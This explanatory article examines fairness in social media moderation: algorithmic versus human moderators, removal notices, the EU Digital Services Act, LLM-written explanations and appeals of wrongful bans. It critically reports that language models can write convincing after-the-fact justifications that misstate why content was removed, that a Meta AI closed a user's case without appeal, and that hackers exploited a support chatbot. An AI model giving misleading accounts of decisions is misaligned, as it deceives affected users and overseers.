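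The algorithm's 0.7-point disadvantage against the contractor could have been due to chance. This comparison may be the most relevant one for large platforms, because their usual alternative to software is a contractor.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether disagreement hurts algorithms more than other moderators. In their full model, the effect of each step of agreement was only 0.06 points larger for algorithms than for the average procedure. Going from strong agreement to strong disagreement would therefore lower an algorithm's rating by an extra 0.24 points, which is negligible. But the per-step estimate has a standard error of 0.26, so the 95% confidence interval for the extra drop runs from about −1.8 to 2.3 points. The study found no sign that disagreement hurts algorithms more, but it could have missed an extra drop as large as the gap between algorithms and experts.

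Agreement probably caused the higher scores, because the researchers assigned the outcomes at random and so chance determined whether a participant got the decision she wanted. The legitimacy score includes satisfaction with how the moderator handled the case, which is close to agreement itself, but the researchers found consistent results when they analysed the five statements separately.

The choice of posts probably made agreement with the decision look more important than it usually is. Opinions about these nine posts were about as divided as they could be, and the study included no clear-cut posts for comparison. If nearly everybody agrees that a scam should be removed, agreement can't explain much of the difference between users' ratings.

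The sample was also small. The standard error for the difference between two procedures was 0.60, so by the rule of thumb used earlier, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.7 points or more. All the participants were bystanders, and they saw each kind of moderator make only one decision.

This last limit matters for Tyler's theory because people may build up goodwill towards an institution over many years. Pan's group gives the example of the US Supreme Court, which decided the disputed 2000 presidential election. The losing side complied quickly, and the court's standing did not measurably suffer. A 15-minute survey about an unfamiliar moderator can't show whether a platform could earn similar goodwill.

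### Most impartial and least trustworthy

When participants compared the four moderators at the end of the survey, 51% named the algorithm as the most impartial, but 34% named it as the least trustworthy. The same person could reasonably give both answers, since an impartial moderator can still be unreliable.

Participants who called the algorithm the most impartial usually said that it had no beliefs or agenda of its own. Of those who called it the least trustworthy, half said that it lacked human understanding and 40% said that it performed poorly. Removing bias does not address these complaints, because they are about competence.

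Opinions of the algorithm were also unusually divided. Another 30% of participants considered it the *most* trustworthy of the four, though many attached conditions. Some said it had to be built fairly, and a few wanted checks on its decisions or an appeal to a human. Although people supposedly want a human judge, 35% of participants named contractors as the least trustworthy and 46% named them as the least impartial.

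### When everybody is on the losing side

Martel and colleagues asked about unwelcome decisions more directly. They told all 3,000 survey participants to suppose that they disagreed with the moderator's decision, then asked about the same five aspects of legitimacy as Pan's group, but on a seven-point scale.

People who imagined losing gave panels of subject experts an average legitimacy rating of 4.17. They rated the algorithm 1.20 points lower and a coin flip 1.39 points lower, so they considered the algorithm barely more legitimate than chance. They rated the head of the social media company about the same as the coin flip.

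Procedure mattered more here than in Pan's study. The gap between experts and algorithms was 20% of the scale's range, compared with 9% in the earlier experiment. But the participants never saw a post, so they had little but the procedure to judge. It is easier to accept an unspecified decision you disagree with than the removal of a joke you liked. They were also considering whether content was harmfully misleading. Expertise is obviously useful for that, but it may not be for judging teasing between runners.

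The TikTok experiment in Indonesia and Pakistan fits the theory less well. It varied whether users could contest a decision, which is a form of voice. Being able to contest made little difference by itself. When an algorithm's decision matched the user's preference, legitimacy was highest if the user could contest it. But when the decision went against the user's preference, legitimacy fell sharply if the user could contest it.

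Tyler's theory suggests the opposite, since a chance to object should matter most to someone who has lost. Perhaps users take an offer to reconsider as an admission that the algorithm might be wrong, which a dissatisfied user is ready to believe. The participants also only read that they could challenge the decision, and nobody listened to them or answered their arguments.

A small experiment outside content moderation had a more encouraging result. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences of a policy issue. Others can then explore these experiences alongside a display of predicted support for the policy. All 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who had used the display trusted the process more and saw it as more legitimate.

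In Ben's case, this might mean letting him read what the member who left the running group said about mockery. He might still want his comment back, but he would know that the rule addressed somebody's real complaint. A platform could hardly do this for every removal, but it could when explaining a new rule.

### What rule-breakers did next

Katsaros and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who had been sanctioned themselves, unlike bystanders, who can judge a procedure at leisure. These users had broken the site's rules on hateful conduct, abuse or self-harm in the previous 30 days. Twitter had made them delete the offending tweet before they could use the site again, so they had already complied, if only by deleting it.

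The survey asked respondents whether Twitter had explained its decision, considered their point of view, treated everybody the same and shown them respect, among other things. Together, these elements of the procedure were more strongly related to overall fairness (standardised coefficient 0.52) than agreement with the decision was (0.35). This seems to reverse Pan's result.

Differences in what each team measured explain much of the conflict. The Twitter survey measured overall fairness by asking whether "the process" of requesting the removal was fair, so the answers unsurprisingly followed people's opinions of the process. Pan's score included satisfaction with the handling of a particular case, which gives the outcome more weight. The Twitter researchers also counted understanding why Twitter wanted the tweet removed as part of the procedure, but a user who thinks the removal was wrong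 may well say that she doesn't understand it.

Feeling respected correlated most strongly with overall fairness (0.64). Having a chance to give one's point of view had the weakest correlation (0.42), while believing that Twitter considered that point of view had a correlation of 0.55. The difference between being able to give a view and believing it was considered is modest, but it fits the way people often fill in feedback forms while suspecting that nobody will read them.

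Users who felt fairly treated were also less likely to break the rules again, but the relation was very weak. The coefficient is −0.05 in the paper's text and −0.07 in its diagram. Even with the larger figure, a user who rated the elements of the procedure one standard deviation higher would be only about 0.04 standard deviations lower in later rule-breaking (0.52 × 0.07). All the predictors together, including earlier violations, explained 3% of the variation in later rule-breaking.

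*The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide that Katsaros co-wrote for Yale's Social Media Governance Initiative (SMGI), notes that agreement with Twitter's decision did not significantly predict later violations. But in the model, neither agreement nor the procedural elements had a significant direct effect. Both were related to later behaviour only through the overall sense of fairness.

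People who generally resent rules might both feel mistreated and offend again, and a survey can't rule this out. Only 5.6% of the users who saw the invitation started the survey, so the angriest or the most cooperative users could easily be overrepresented.

An experiment on Facebook avoids some of these problems. According to SMGI, researchers randomly chose some users to receive a lesson about the platform's rules in the week after a removal. These users broke slightly fewer rules afterwards and submitted fewer appeals. The lesson made the process more transparent, as the theory recommends, but it also taught people the rules. In the Twitter survey, a third of the rule-breakers said they thought their tweet was appropriate, and such people might behave differently once they know the rules, however they feel about the platform.

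A later survey of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, found no significant relation between perceived fairness and later removals (Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler 2025, as summarised in the course notes *Psychology of Content Moderation*). People on Nextdoor use their real names, and volunteer neighbours vote on many removals, so if fair treatment matters because it signals membership of a group, it should matter there.

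The Nextdoor result doesn't really contradict the Twitter one. The Nextdoor estimate was −0.032 (p = 0.532), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.13 to 0.07, and the Twitter figure is well within that range. About a third of the Nextdoor users whose content was removed didn't remember the removal, so their opinions about its fairness can't be worth much.

The Nextdoor users weighed the fairness of the outcome and the fairness of the process about equally. Those who felt fairly treated visited the site slightly more often in the following months. How often users visit may matter more to a platform than the number of repeat offences, which can also fall because users leave.

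### Whether an algorithm can treat people fairly

None of these results requires the moderator to be human. Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023) argue in *Online Content Moderation* that platforms can build the conditions for procedural justice into automated decisions. They concede that automation and procedural justice seem to conflict, because being heard, receiving an explanation and being treated with respect all sound like things one person does for another. After reviewing recent studies of platforms whose users experienced enforcement as fair, they conclude that the two need not conflict if designers understand what people like and dislike about algorithms.

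The guide from SMGI says that users often feel their case has fallen into a "black hole of automation", and that many find this disrespectful. It recommends more personal messages and honesty about which parts of the process involve people. It also cites a study of Reddit in which explanations from bots and humans were followed by similar rates of later removals, which suggests that explanations keep at least some of their benefit when they come from a bot.

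An experiment about government decisions supports the argument more strongly. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 Germans letters about refugee transfers, daycare places and university admissions. An official had signed some of the letters, while others stated that the decision was fully automated. Some letters gave no reasons, some referred only to "applicable regulations", and the most informative explained the particular case, for instance by telling a mother that the daycare centres she had chosen had no free places.

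When given no reasons, participants rated automated decisions 0.58 points less fair than human ones on a seven-point scale. When given an explanation of what had caused the decision in the particular case, the gap shrank to 0.17 points. The explanation raised ratings of human decisions by 0.82 points and of automated decisions by 1.21, so an automated decision with a specific explanation scored 0.63 points higher (1.21 − 0.58) than a human decision with no explanation.

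If this held for moderation, a platform could gain more by explaining its automated removals than by having contractors remove content without explanation. Moderation decisions are harder to explain, however. The mother can check whether the daycare centre is full, whereas telling Ben that his comment is "demeaning" only repeats the judgment he disputes. A more detailed explanation might show him exactly where the software misunderstood the joke.

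In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments in which Americans read about human or AI judges deciding consumer disputes, bail and criminal sentences. Participants considered the human judges fairer overall, but giving the parties a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge. In some circumstances, an AI judge that offered a hearing or an understandable decision seemed as fair as a human judge who didn't.

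Chen and colleagues also found that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the gap than doubts about whether the judge had understood the person or let them speak. If that is right, people may become more accepting of automated judges as the technology improves and they see evidence of the improvement. But the analysis was exploratory, and participants were imagining somebody else's trial.

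A more serious objection is that people may feel heard when they haven't been. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that adjudication is distinctive because it gives the affected person a right to present evidence and reasoned arguments. If the judge can't respond to reasons, the hearing is a sham, even if the person is satisfied afterwards. Jeremy Waldron similarly argues that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

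Research on voice makes this objection more pressing. According to SMGI, people value the chance to explain themselves even when it doesn't change the result. As with the word suggestions in Molina and Sundar's experiment, a platform might therefore gain some acceptance by asking for Ben's explanation and then ignoring it. A moderation professional interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that efforts to improve moderation often have little to do with efforts to improve how people perceive it.

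A platform can partly test whether software can respond to reasons. A classifier that scores only Ben's comment will give the same score whatever he says in his defence. With LLM moderation, the platform can submit his explanation along with the post and the policy and ask for a new verdict. It could submit the same comment once with a relevant fact, such as Ana's laughing reply, and once with an irrelevant one, such as Ben's bad week at work. If the relevant fact changes borderline verdicts and the irrelevant one doesn't, Ben's participation has some effect on the decision. If both change verdicts equally often, or neither changes them, Fuller's objection stands.

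The same test should apply to human moderators. Pan's group notes that contractors have very little time and must follow detailed guidelines, so a contractor may never read Ben's explanation either. Someone who believes only a person can show respect will still prefer the contractor, but by Fuller's standard, a human who can't consider Ben's argument gives him no better a hearing than software that ignores it.

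## What removal notices explain and how users respond

To argue against the removal of his comment, Ben needs to know which rule it broke, which words broke it, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it. Many notices include much less. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* complained that TikTok's notices mention only a violation of the Community Guidelines, and that users who click the appeal button have no idea what happens next.

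### Three notices for one comment

Suppose the software took Ben's comment for a real insult. The platform could send him any of these notices:

- **Bare notice:** "We removed your comment because it violates our Community Guidelines."
- **Rule citation:** "We removed your comment because it violates our rule against demeaning other users."
- **Case-specific explanation:** "Our software removed your comment because it calls another user's race time 'pathetic' and compares her with a dead relative. It found no sign that she took this as a joke. Our rule against demeaning other users allows jokes only when the other person is clearly in on them."

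| What Ben learns | Bare notice | Rule citation | Case-specific explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| The words at fault | No | No | Yes |
| How the platform interprets the rule | No | No | Yes |
| What the software missed | No | No | Yes, Ana's laughing reply |
| Whether software decided | No | No | Yes |

A platform could add appeal instructions to any of the three, but only the case-specific explanation shows Ben that he can point to Ana's reply in an appeal. If the notice had explained that the rule forbids mock insults even between friends, Ana's reply would be irrelevant, and Ben would have to object to the rule itself. If it had explained that the running group no longer wants such jokes, he might simply stop making them. With only the rule citation, he has to guess which of these problems he faces.

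The explanation does not make the comment less ambiguous. The member who thought Ana's laugh was forced can read the same notice and still want the comment removed, but Ben and that member would at least know what they disagree about.

### What people thought about losing a post

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed Reddit users whose posts had just been removed. A program collected recent posts, waited three hours, and sent a survey invitation to everyone whose post moderators had removed in the meantime. About 8% of the people contacted replied, which left 907 usable responses. Because the invitation arrived within hours of the post, respondents were reacting to a recent removal, unlike the Nextdoor users who had forgotten theirs.

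About 60% of respondents considered the removal of their post unfair, and 24% considered it fair. Almost three quarters had not suspected that moderators would remove it. Reddit did not automatically notify people of removals, and 42% learned of theirs only from the researchers' invitation. Only 40% said they had received an explanation.

The researchers also sorted 849 written answers by theme. In 37% of them, people did not understand why their post had been removed, while 18% accepted the removal as appropriate. One respondent didn't mind the removal but objected to not being told. Less than 4% complained about mistakes by automated tools. This is weak evidence that people were content with automation, since many did not know who or what had removed their post. Even among those who received an explanation, 29% couldn't tell whether it came from a bot or a person.

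People who had received an explanation rated the removal as fairer (standardised coefficient 0.38) and were slightly more willing to post in the community again (0.09). Within this group, those who learned something new from the explanation rated the removal as fairer (0.20). Whether they thought a human or a bot had written the explanation made no detectable difference, but the regression has a single coefficient for three answers (human, bot and unsure), so it doesn't cleanly compare humans with bots.

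These are correlations. Moderators who explain removals may also write better rules and make fewer mistakes, which would give users other reasons to think the moderators are fair.

Clear rules were associated with higher ratings of fairness and more willingness to post again. Reading the rules before posting was associated with lower ratings of fairness (−0.31). The paper's abstract reports a positive relation, but the regression and the discussion both report a negative one. A negative relation makes sense, since someone who has read the rules and tried to follow them has more reason to feel wronged by a removal than someone who hasn't read them.

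A vague rule can frustrate even a user who knows which rule the moderators applied. Moderators of a community devoted to vaporwave, a style of music and art, removed one respondent's post because it "didn't fit the aesthetic". The respondent thought that it did fit, and planned to post less in future. This user knew the rule but still needed an explanation of what the moderators counted as vaporwave, and perhaps a few examples of posts that did and didn't qualify.

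Jhaver and colleagues don't recommend revealing everything. They cite a study in which too much information about a system reduced trust, and they warn that people who want to post abuse can use details of the moderation process to evade it. Telling Ben that "pathetic" contributed to the removal helps him defend his joke, but a harasser given the same explanation may try "p4thetic" next time.

### The theories people form without a reason

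When a platform gives no reason for removing content, people come up with their own. Researchers call these informal beliefs about how a system works "folk theories." West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation and examined how these theories affected their feelings about the platforms and their attempts to get decisions changed. West concluded that moderation should educate users more and punish them less.

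Several Reddit respondents suspected political bias. One, who had received no removal notice, wrote of being "punished for disagreeing with the mods' personal opinions". Jhaver and colleagues did not establish how often these suspicions were correct, and some may well have been.

A theory like this is hard to dislodge. Suppose Ben had argued with another runner the day before his comment disappeared. He might decide that she reported him out of spite. A bare notice wouldn't contradict that theory, and neither would a second one a month later. If the notice had stated that software found the comment without a user report, he could have dropped the idea at once.

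Users can suspect that a platform has shadowbanned them, meaning that it hides their posts from other people without telling them, even when it hasn't. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) describes a Reddit community where users who suspect a shadowban can post to check. A bot replies by telling them whether Reddit has shadowbanned them and listing their recent posts that moderators have removed. The bot gives no reasons, but it can still end a false suspicion.

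People act on these beliefs whether or not they are true. According to the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning*, many marginalised users who believed that platforms had shadowbanned them felt frustrated, had fewer engagements on social media and thought badly of the platforms. The fall in engagement could be a result of the belief or the reason for it, since a user whose posts suddenly get fewer replies may conclude that the platform is hiding them.

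### Whether people behave differently afterwards

A platform may care less about whether a user considers a removal fair than about what that user posts next. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts to find out what happened after removals. According to the abstract, reproduced in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, explanations reduced the odds that moderators would remove a user's later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

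One participant in the Discourse discussion argued that a message should give reasons a user can act on, even if a moderator only picks them from a menu. Another thought the label "inappropriate" needed more detail, and imagined a user demanding to know what it meant.

A later drop in removals can mean that users have learned the rules or that they have stopped posting. Suppose 100 users write ten posts each and moderators remove 200 of those posts, or 20%. If half of the users leave and the rest carry on as before, moderators will remove only 100 posts in the next period, even though nobody has learned anything. The share of posts removed would still be 20%, which would show that the remaining users had not changed their behavior.

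More recent research by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu looked at the quality of posts as well as rule violations. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, reports that the study covered about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 Reddit communities. After a removal, users tended to break fewer rules and receive more upvotes, and both effects were stronger when moderators had given an explanation or guidelines. Users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed.

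Users' posts would probably improve somewhat after a removal even if the users learned nothing from it. Researchers start tracking a user when a post is removed, and that post is likely to be worse than the user's average, so the next one will often be better. The users who keep posting may also be those who were already more careful. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating community whose moderators usually reply to a removed comment and explain how to appeal. Removal reduced rule-breaking immediately afterwards, but the study found no evidence that it improved behaviour in other ways.

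The Reddit study by Zhou and colleagues, which found more compliance after removals by bots, also tried to measure withdrawal. It compares the number of posts a user makes in a fixed period after a removal with the number made in an equal period before it, adding one for the removed post:

*x* = ln(posts after / (posts before + 1))

A formula then turns *x* into an estimated probability that the user has withdrawn:

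P = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443(*x* + 1.846)))

If Ben made 18 posts before the removal and three afterwards, *x* is ln(3/19), or about −1.85, and the estimated probability of withdrawal is 50%. Activity must therefore fall to about 16% of its earlier level for the estimate to reach 50%. If his activity had not changed, *x* would be zero and the estimate would still be 6.5%.

That baseline matters for interpreting the results. The average estimate was 8.1% after removals for formatting and 14.5% after removals for harmful or illegal content. These figures are useful for comparing kinds of removal, but they aren't the percentages of users who left. The measure also misses self-censorship that doesn't change the number of public posts. If Ben sends his jokes to Ana privately and posts the same number of bland congratulations in public, his *x* is zero.

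Zhou and colleagues also examined how the wording of an explanation related to later violations. Longer, more elaborate messages were followed by more resistance, and the relation was much stronger for harmful or illegal content (slope 0.90) than for account issues (0.19). Messages with step-by-step reasoning were followed by less resistance when the violation concerned formatting, where a user can see what to correct, but by more resistance when it concerned account issues.

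Moderators may write longer messages to people who are already being difficult, so the length may not have caused the resistance. Most users in every group also had almost no later removals, so the averages depend on a small minority. Even so, a platform has little reason to think that longer explanations are better. One sentence is enough to tell Ben that the software missed Ana's reply.

### What European law requires

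Article 17 of the Digital Services Act turns several of these recommendations into legal duties. Services that host users' content must give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content or accounts because of illegality or a breach of the service's terms. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must include:

- the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies;
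- the facts and circumstances on which the decision relied;
- whether the provider used automated means;
- the law or contractual term, and why the content falls under it;
- how the user can seek redress.

The bare notice about Ben's comment doesn't meet the requirements on this list. Neither does the rule citation, which gives no facts and doesn't explain why the comment is demeaning. The case-specific explanation comes close, but it would still need to include instructions for contesting the decision.

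The duty also covers any other restriction of visibility, including demotion, according to the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A platform that hides someone's posts for breaking its rules would therefore have to inform that person, which should reduce false suspicions of shadowbanning.

Online platforms must also submit their statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Before the act existed, Suzor, West and colleagues argued that notices to individuals would not be enough, and that researchers, journalists and civil society needed detailed data on large numbers of decisions. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary compared with transparency reports and audits, because platforms have to keep adding decisions as they make them.

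The large number of reasons submitted has not guaranteed that they are useful. *Record Sufficiency* notes that empirical studies have found that platforms differ widely in what they submit. A study cited in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) concludes in its title that the database "falls short of its regulatory objectives". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* itself uses language models to connect the database's categories with the platforms' own terms and conditions. Such work is useful because readers can learn little from a general category about which of a platform's rules the user broke, or how.

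A researcher could test how specific the statements are by looking for repeated text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone can search the statements' free-text fields and download the database in daily files. If a platform uses the same sentence for 50,000 removed insults, that sentence can't identify what was wrong with any particular insult, although the same repetition would be reasonable for 50,000 copies of one scam.

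Platforms must leave personal data out of their submissions to the database, so an entry about Ben's comment could not name or otherwise identify Ana. Ben's own notice could be more specific. The entry might also look complete but give the wrong reason, and a researcher who couldn't see the comment would have no way of knowing. The database is therefore better suited to comparing platforms' reporting than to judging whether individual users received good explanations.

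### Explanations written by a language model

Case-specific explanations take time to write. Moderators removed more than 204 million Reddit posts in the first half of 2025, according to Alsup. Explaining each removal by hand, at two minutes apiece, would take 6.8 million hours, or roughly the full-time work of 6,800 people for those six months. Much of this content was presumably spam that needs no personal reply, but the volume still makes it appealing to have a language model write the notices.

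Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that language models may be more useful for explaining moderation decisions than for making them more accurate. In easy cases, such as obvious spam, users want the right decision quickly, and older classifiers already provide it cheaply. Hard cases may have no agreed right decision. One of Huang's examples is "William is such a Cheesehead", which an American may read as a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan and a Dutch reader as an old slur. Even expert judges disagree on hard cases. Of the 43 free-speech cases the US Supreme Court decided in the 20 years before June 2024, 26 had dissenting opinions.

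For hard cases, Huang would therefore judge a moderation system by its legitimacy, which depends on the quality of its reasons and on users' chances to take part. A good explanation should address the facts, the rule, the context and the user's concerns, but it need not persuade everyone that the decision was right. Accuracy still matters to Huang, as does the distribution of errors. A system that is right 99.99% of the time could still be unacceptable if most of the remaining errors fell on a minority group.

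Huang judges that language models justify decisions better than traditional classifiers, about as well as ordinary human moderators, and less well than experts. These ratings are judgments based on a review of other research, not measurements. Huang also proposes that language models write explanations for decisions made by classifiers or people, and cites research in which models that struggled with contextual content could still explain a case well once given the human verdict.

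That ability is useful but also the best reason to be wary. A model that can't work out on its own whether Ben's comment breaks the rule, but can convincingly defend the removal when told to, might defend the opposite decision just as convincingly. In the experiment with reclaimed slurs, the models' explanations also did not always match their verdicts.

Suppose a classifier scores Ben's comment 0.83, mostly because of the word "pathetic", and the platform removes it because the threshold is 0.8. A language model is given the comment, the rule and the verdict, and writes a polite notice saying that the mention of a dead grandmother was insensitive. Ben finds this reasonable and posts "Pathetic. My cat is faster" instead, which the platform also removes. The explanation satisfied him but misled him about what to change.

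Huang concedes that language models invent things and reproduce biases, but argues that imperfect explanations can still be convincing and leave users generally satisfied. Ben's satisfaction lasted only until his second removal, so satisfaction is a poor test of an explanation's quality.

A better defence of Huang's position is that people also decide first and give reasons afterwards. A court's written judgment has to justify the result, and lawyers don't normally ask how the judge first arrived at it. A human moderator may dislike a comment at a glance and then look for the rule it breaks. This can be legitimate, as long as the moderator restores the comment when no rule fits. A language model that has to defend every removal gives the user no such protection. The platform could instead ask the model to judge the comment before showing it the classifier's verdict, and send the case to a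 person if the two disagree.

Even a good justification may not satisfy Article 17, which requires the facts and circumstances the provider relied on. If the platform relied on a classifier's score and the notice gives Ben only reasons that a language model generated afterward, the notice doesn't accurately describe the decision. An LLM moderator narrows this gap when it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because that reasoning can affect the verdict, though it could still leave out something that influenced the result.

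A platform can check whether an explanation identifies words that affected the decision by deleting the passage cited in the notice and running the original decision system again. If the comment still scores 0.82 without the mention of the grandmother, that mention was not what put it over the threshold. However, a comment can break a rule in two ways at once. If "pathetic" and the mention of the grandmother would each have been enough for removal, deleting only one does not change the decision, although both are real reasons. The platform would have to delete them separately and then together.

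Running this check on a sample of removals would show how often the explanations mislead people. The platform could also disclose in each notice that a classifier removed the comment and that a language model wrote the explanation afterwards. Ben would then know to defend the whole comment, not only the sentence about his grandmother.

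## Appeals and mistaken account bans

A good notice can tell Ben that the software missed Ana's laughing reply, but he still needs someone who will look at the reply and can change the decision. According to *User Appeals*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for trust and safety workers, appeals are meant to correct mistakes, let affected users be heard, and show a platform how well people understand its policies. A platform can learn from Ben's appeal without doing anything for him, so merely offering an appeal won't repair his trust.

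### What an appeal has to do

An appeal against a ban must go to a reviewer, either a person or a different program, who could disagree with the original decision. Suppose a platform's software bans 10,000 accounts, 200 of them by mistake, and all 200 of those users appeal. If the platform runs the same software again on the same information, it will reject every appeal. An independent reviewer who misses one mistake in ten would leave only 20 people wrongly banned. If that reviewer accepts the software's decision without checking in half of the cases, 110 people stay banned, 100 because nobody checked their cases and 10 because the reviewer missed the mistake.

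The reviewer also needs new information, such as Ana's reply, because one who sees only Ben's comment may well repeat the mistake. If the appeal fails, Ben needs reasons that respond to what he submitted; otherwise, he can't tell whether anybody read it.

If an appeal succeeds, the platform has to give back what the user lost. This is hard even for a comment, because few people are still reading the thread a week later. A banned account may hold years of photographs, messages and business contacts, which the platform can restore only if it hasn't deleted them. It would make sense for the platform to keep a banned user's data until the last possible appeal is over.

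### An experiment with appeals that could not succeed

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several ways of appealing an unfavourable automated decision with having no appeal at all. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy they found the decision-making, and how much control they felt they had. To the researchers' surprise, none of the appeal designs improved these perceptions.

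This is weaker support than it looks for the view that no remedy will make automated moderation acceptable. Every appeal failed, and Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) point out in *AppealMod* that participants were dealing with hypothetical cases and that nothing they wrote could change the outcome.

The experiment therefore tested the value of being heard with no chance of winning. Tyler's theory of procedural justice predicts that a hearing helps even then, so the result counts against that part of the theory, at least for imagined cases on social media. It is much weaker evidence about a system in which some people do get their accounts back.

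Vaccaro's doctoral thesis, *Configuration and control in social media systems* (2020), reports that, in odd contrast to appeals, settings that supposedly let users control an automated system made them more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. Perhaps this is because users can't easily tell when a setting does nothing, whereas they know when they have lost an appeal.

In their written appeals, many participants asked for a human to review the case. Participants defended their behaviour and added context, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, to the use of automation, and to the system's inconsistency. Restoring a post can answer a user's defence of their behaviour, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks software shouldn't judge people at all.

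An appeal can also correct one decision without fixing its cause. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, describe how Facebook once required people to use their real names and its software repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill. Facebook suspended Lance Brown Eyes and later let him change his name back. Many other users appealed too, but the company did not change the automated system until the community went to the press.

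Vaccaro and her co-authors held nine design workshops with people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists, groups that had experienced problems with moderation. Their proposals included better communication, more compassion and representation for groups like theirs. Representation could have helped in the surname case, because somebody who knew such names might have spotted the pattern. After a successful appeal, a platform should at least look for other decisions with the same cause.

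### Account bans in 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors to enforce its rules. It promised to deploy the systems only after they had consistently performed better than its existing methods. It said people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals of disabled accounts. It also launched an AI support assistant to help users see why it had removed their content and how to appeal.

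The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, was its first decision about a permanent account ban. Meta had banned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but was worried that Meta had acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. A victim without such contacts would have had no way to get help.

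The Board also received more than 750 eligible public comments, mostly from people who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had never posted anything like it. Others had lost their accounts after strangers broke into them. Some reported Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. These people chose to write in, and the Board describes their experiences as anecdotal, so the comments can't show how common such mistakes are.

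The Board's principles for fair appeals would have helped many of these users. It wants users to be able to explain their appeals in writing, and suggests letting them indicate that a post was satire or news reporting. It considers an appeal ineffective if the platform only runs the same information through the same automated process again. The Board thinks AI could make reviews more accurate by taking users' explanations into account, but it wants platforms to prioritise human review in edge cases, especially where a single violation can lead to an account ban.

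Meta's rules on bans were also hard to follow. One of its pages stated that users might be unable to create content for 30 days after five strikes, while another stated ten strikes. McConnell, a member of the Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the difference between a "severe" violation and an "egregious" one was unclear. The distinction matters because an egregious violation can lead to an immediate permanent ban, whereas a severe one adds a strike. On Instagram, Meta's only temporary penalty was to stop users from broadcasting live.

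In July, the New York Times reported on several wrongful bans. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the case of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March, Meta flagged their accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Hanson appealed. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

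Another user, Athenia Rodney, had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had taken them over. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer protection agency) and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of this worked until the newspaper intervened. Like the threatened journalist in the Board's case, she needed help from outside the normal process.

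By then, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Constantin adds that Meta had laid off thousands of employees since the March announcement, including some who did this kind of work.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human moderators and catch 10% more violations. He also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. His reply is a good argument against handing the first decision back to people, but it responds poorly to Hanson's complaint about her appeal, because a fair review should have been able to correct the mistake whichever tool had made it.

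Even with better tools, the total number of mistakes can rise. If Roberts's figure means Meta makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision, about 15% more decisions would cancel out the improvement (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15). According to McConnell, Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for legitimate reasons. If it disabled two billion and was wrong about one in 100,000, it would ban 20,000 accounts by mistake.

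People whose accounts have been stolen need a quick way to recover them, but thieves will try to use the same route. Constantin also reports that in May, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A platform therefore has good reason to ask Rodney for identity documents, provided that a person reviews them.

Complaints continued into the autumn. On 1 October, TechRadar's *It feels almost sick to me* reported that Jasmine Ault had lost Facebook and Instagram accounts containing 20 years of memories. Ault could reach only AI chatbots, and Meta's AI closed her case without letting her appeal.

 

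Other companies make such mistakes too. In *A Bug In Discord's Safety Systems Incorrectly Banned Accounts Since May*, Washenko (2026) reported in July that a software fault at Discord, a chat platform, may have caused around 8,200 mistaken bans.

### The right to a second opinion in Europe

In the European Union, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to handle users' complaints about moderation decisions, including account suspensions. Under Article 20(6), platforms cannot decide these complaints solely by automated means, but they can still use software to make the original decision.

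The word "solely" leaves open how much a person has to do. An employee who confirms 1,000 of the software's recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. This review might satisfy the wording of the rule, but Ben could hardly expect the employee to read the thread.

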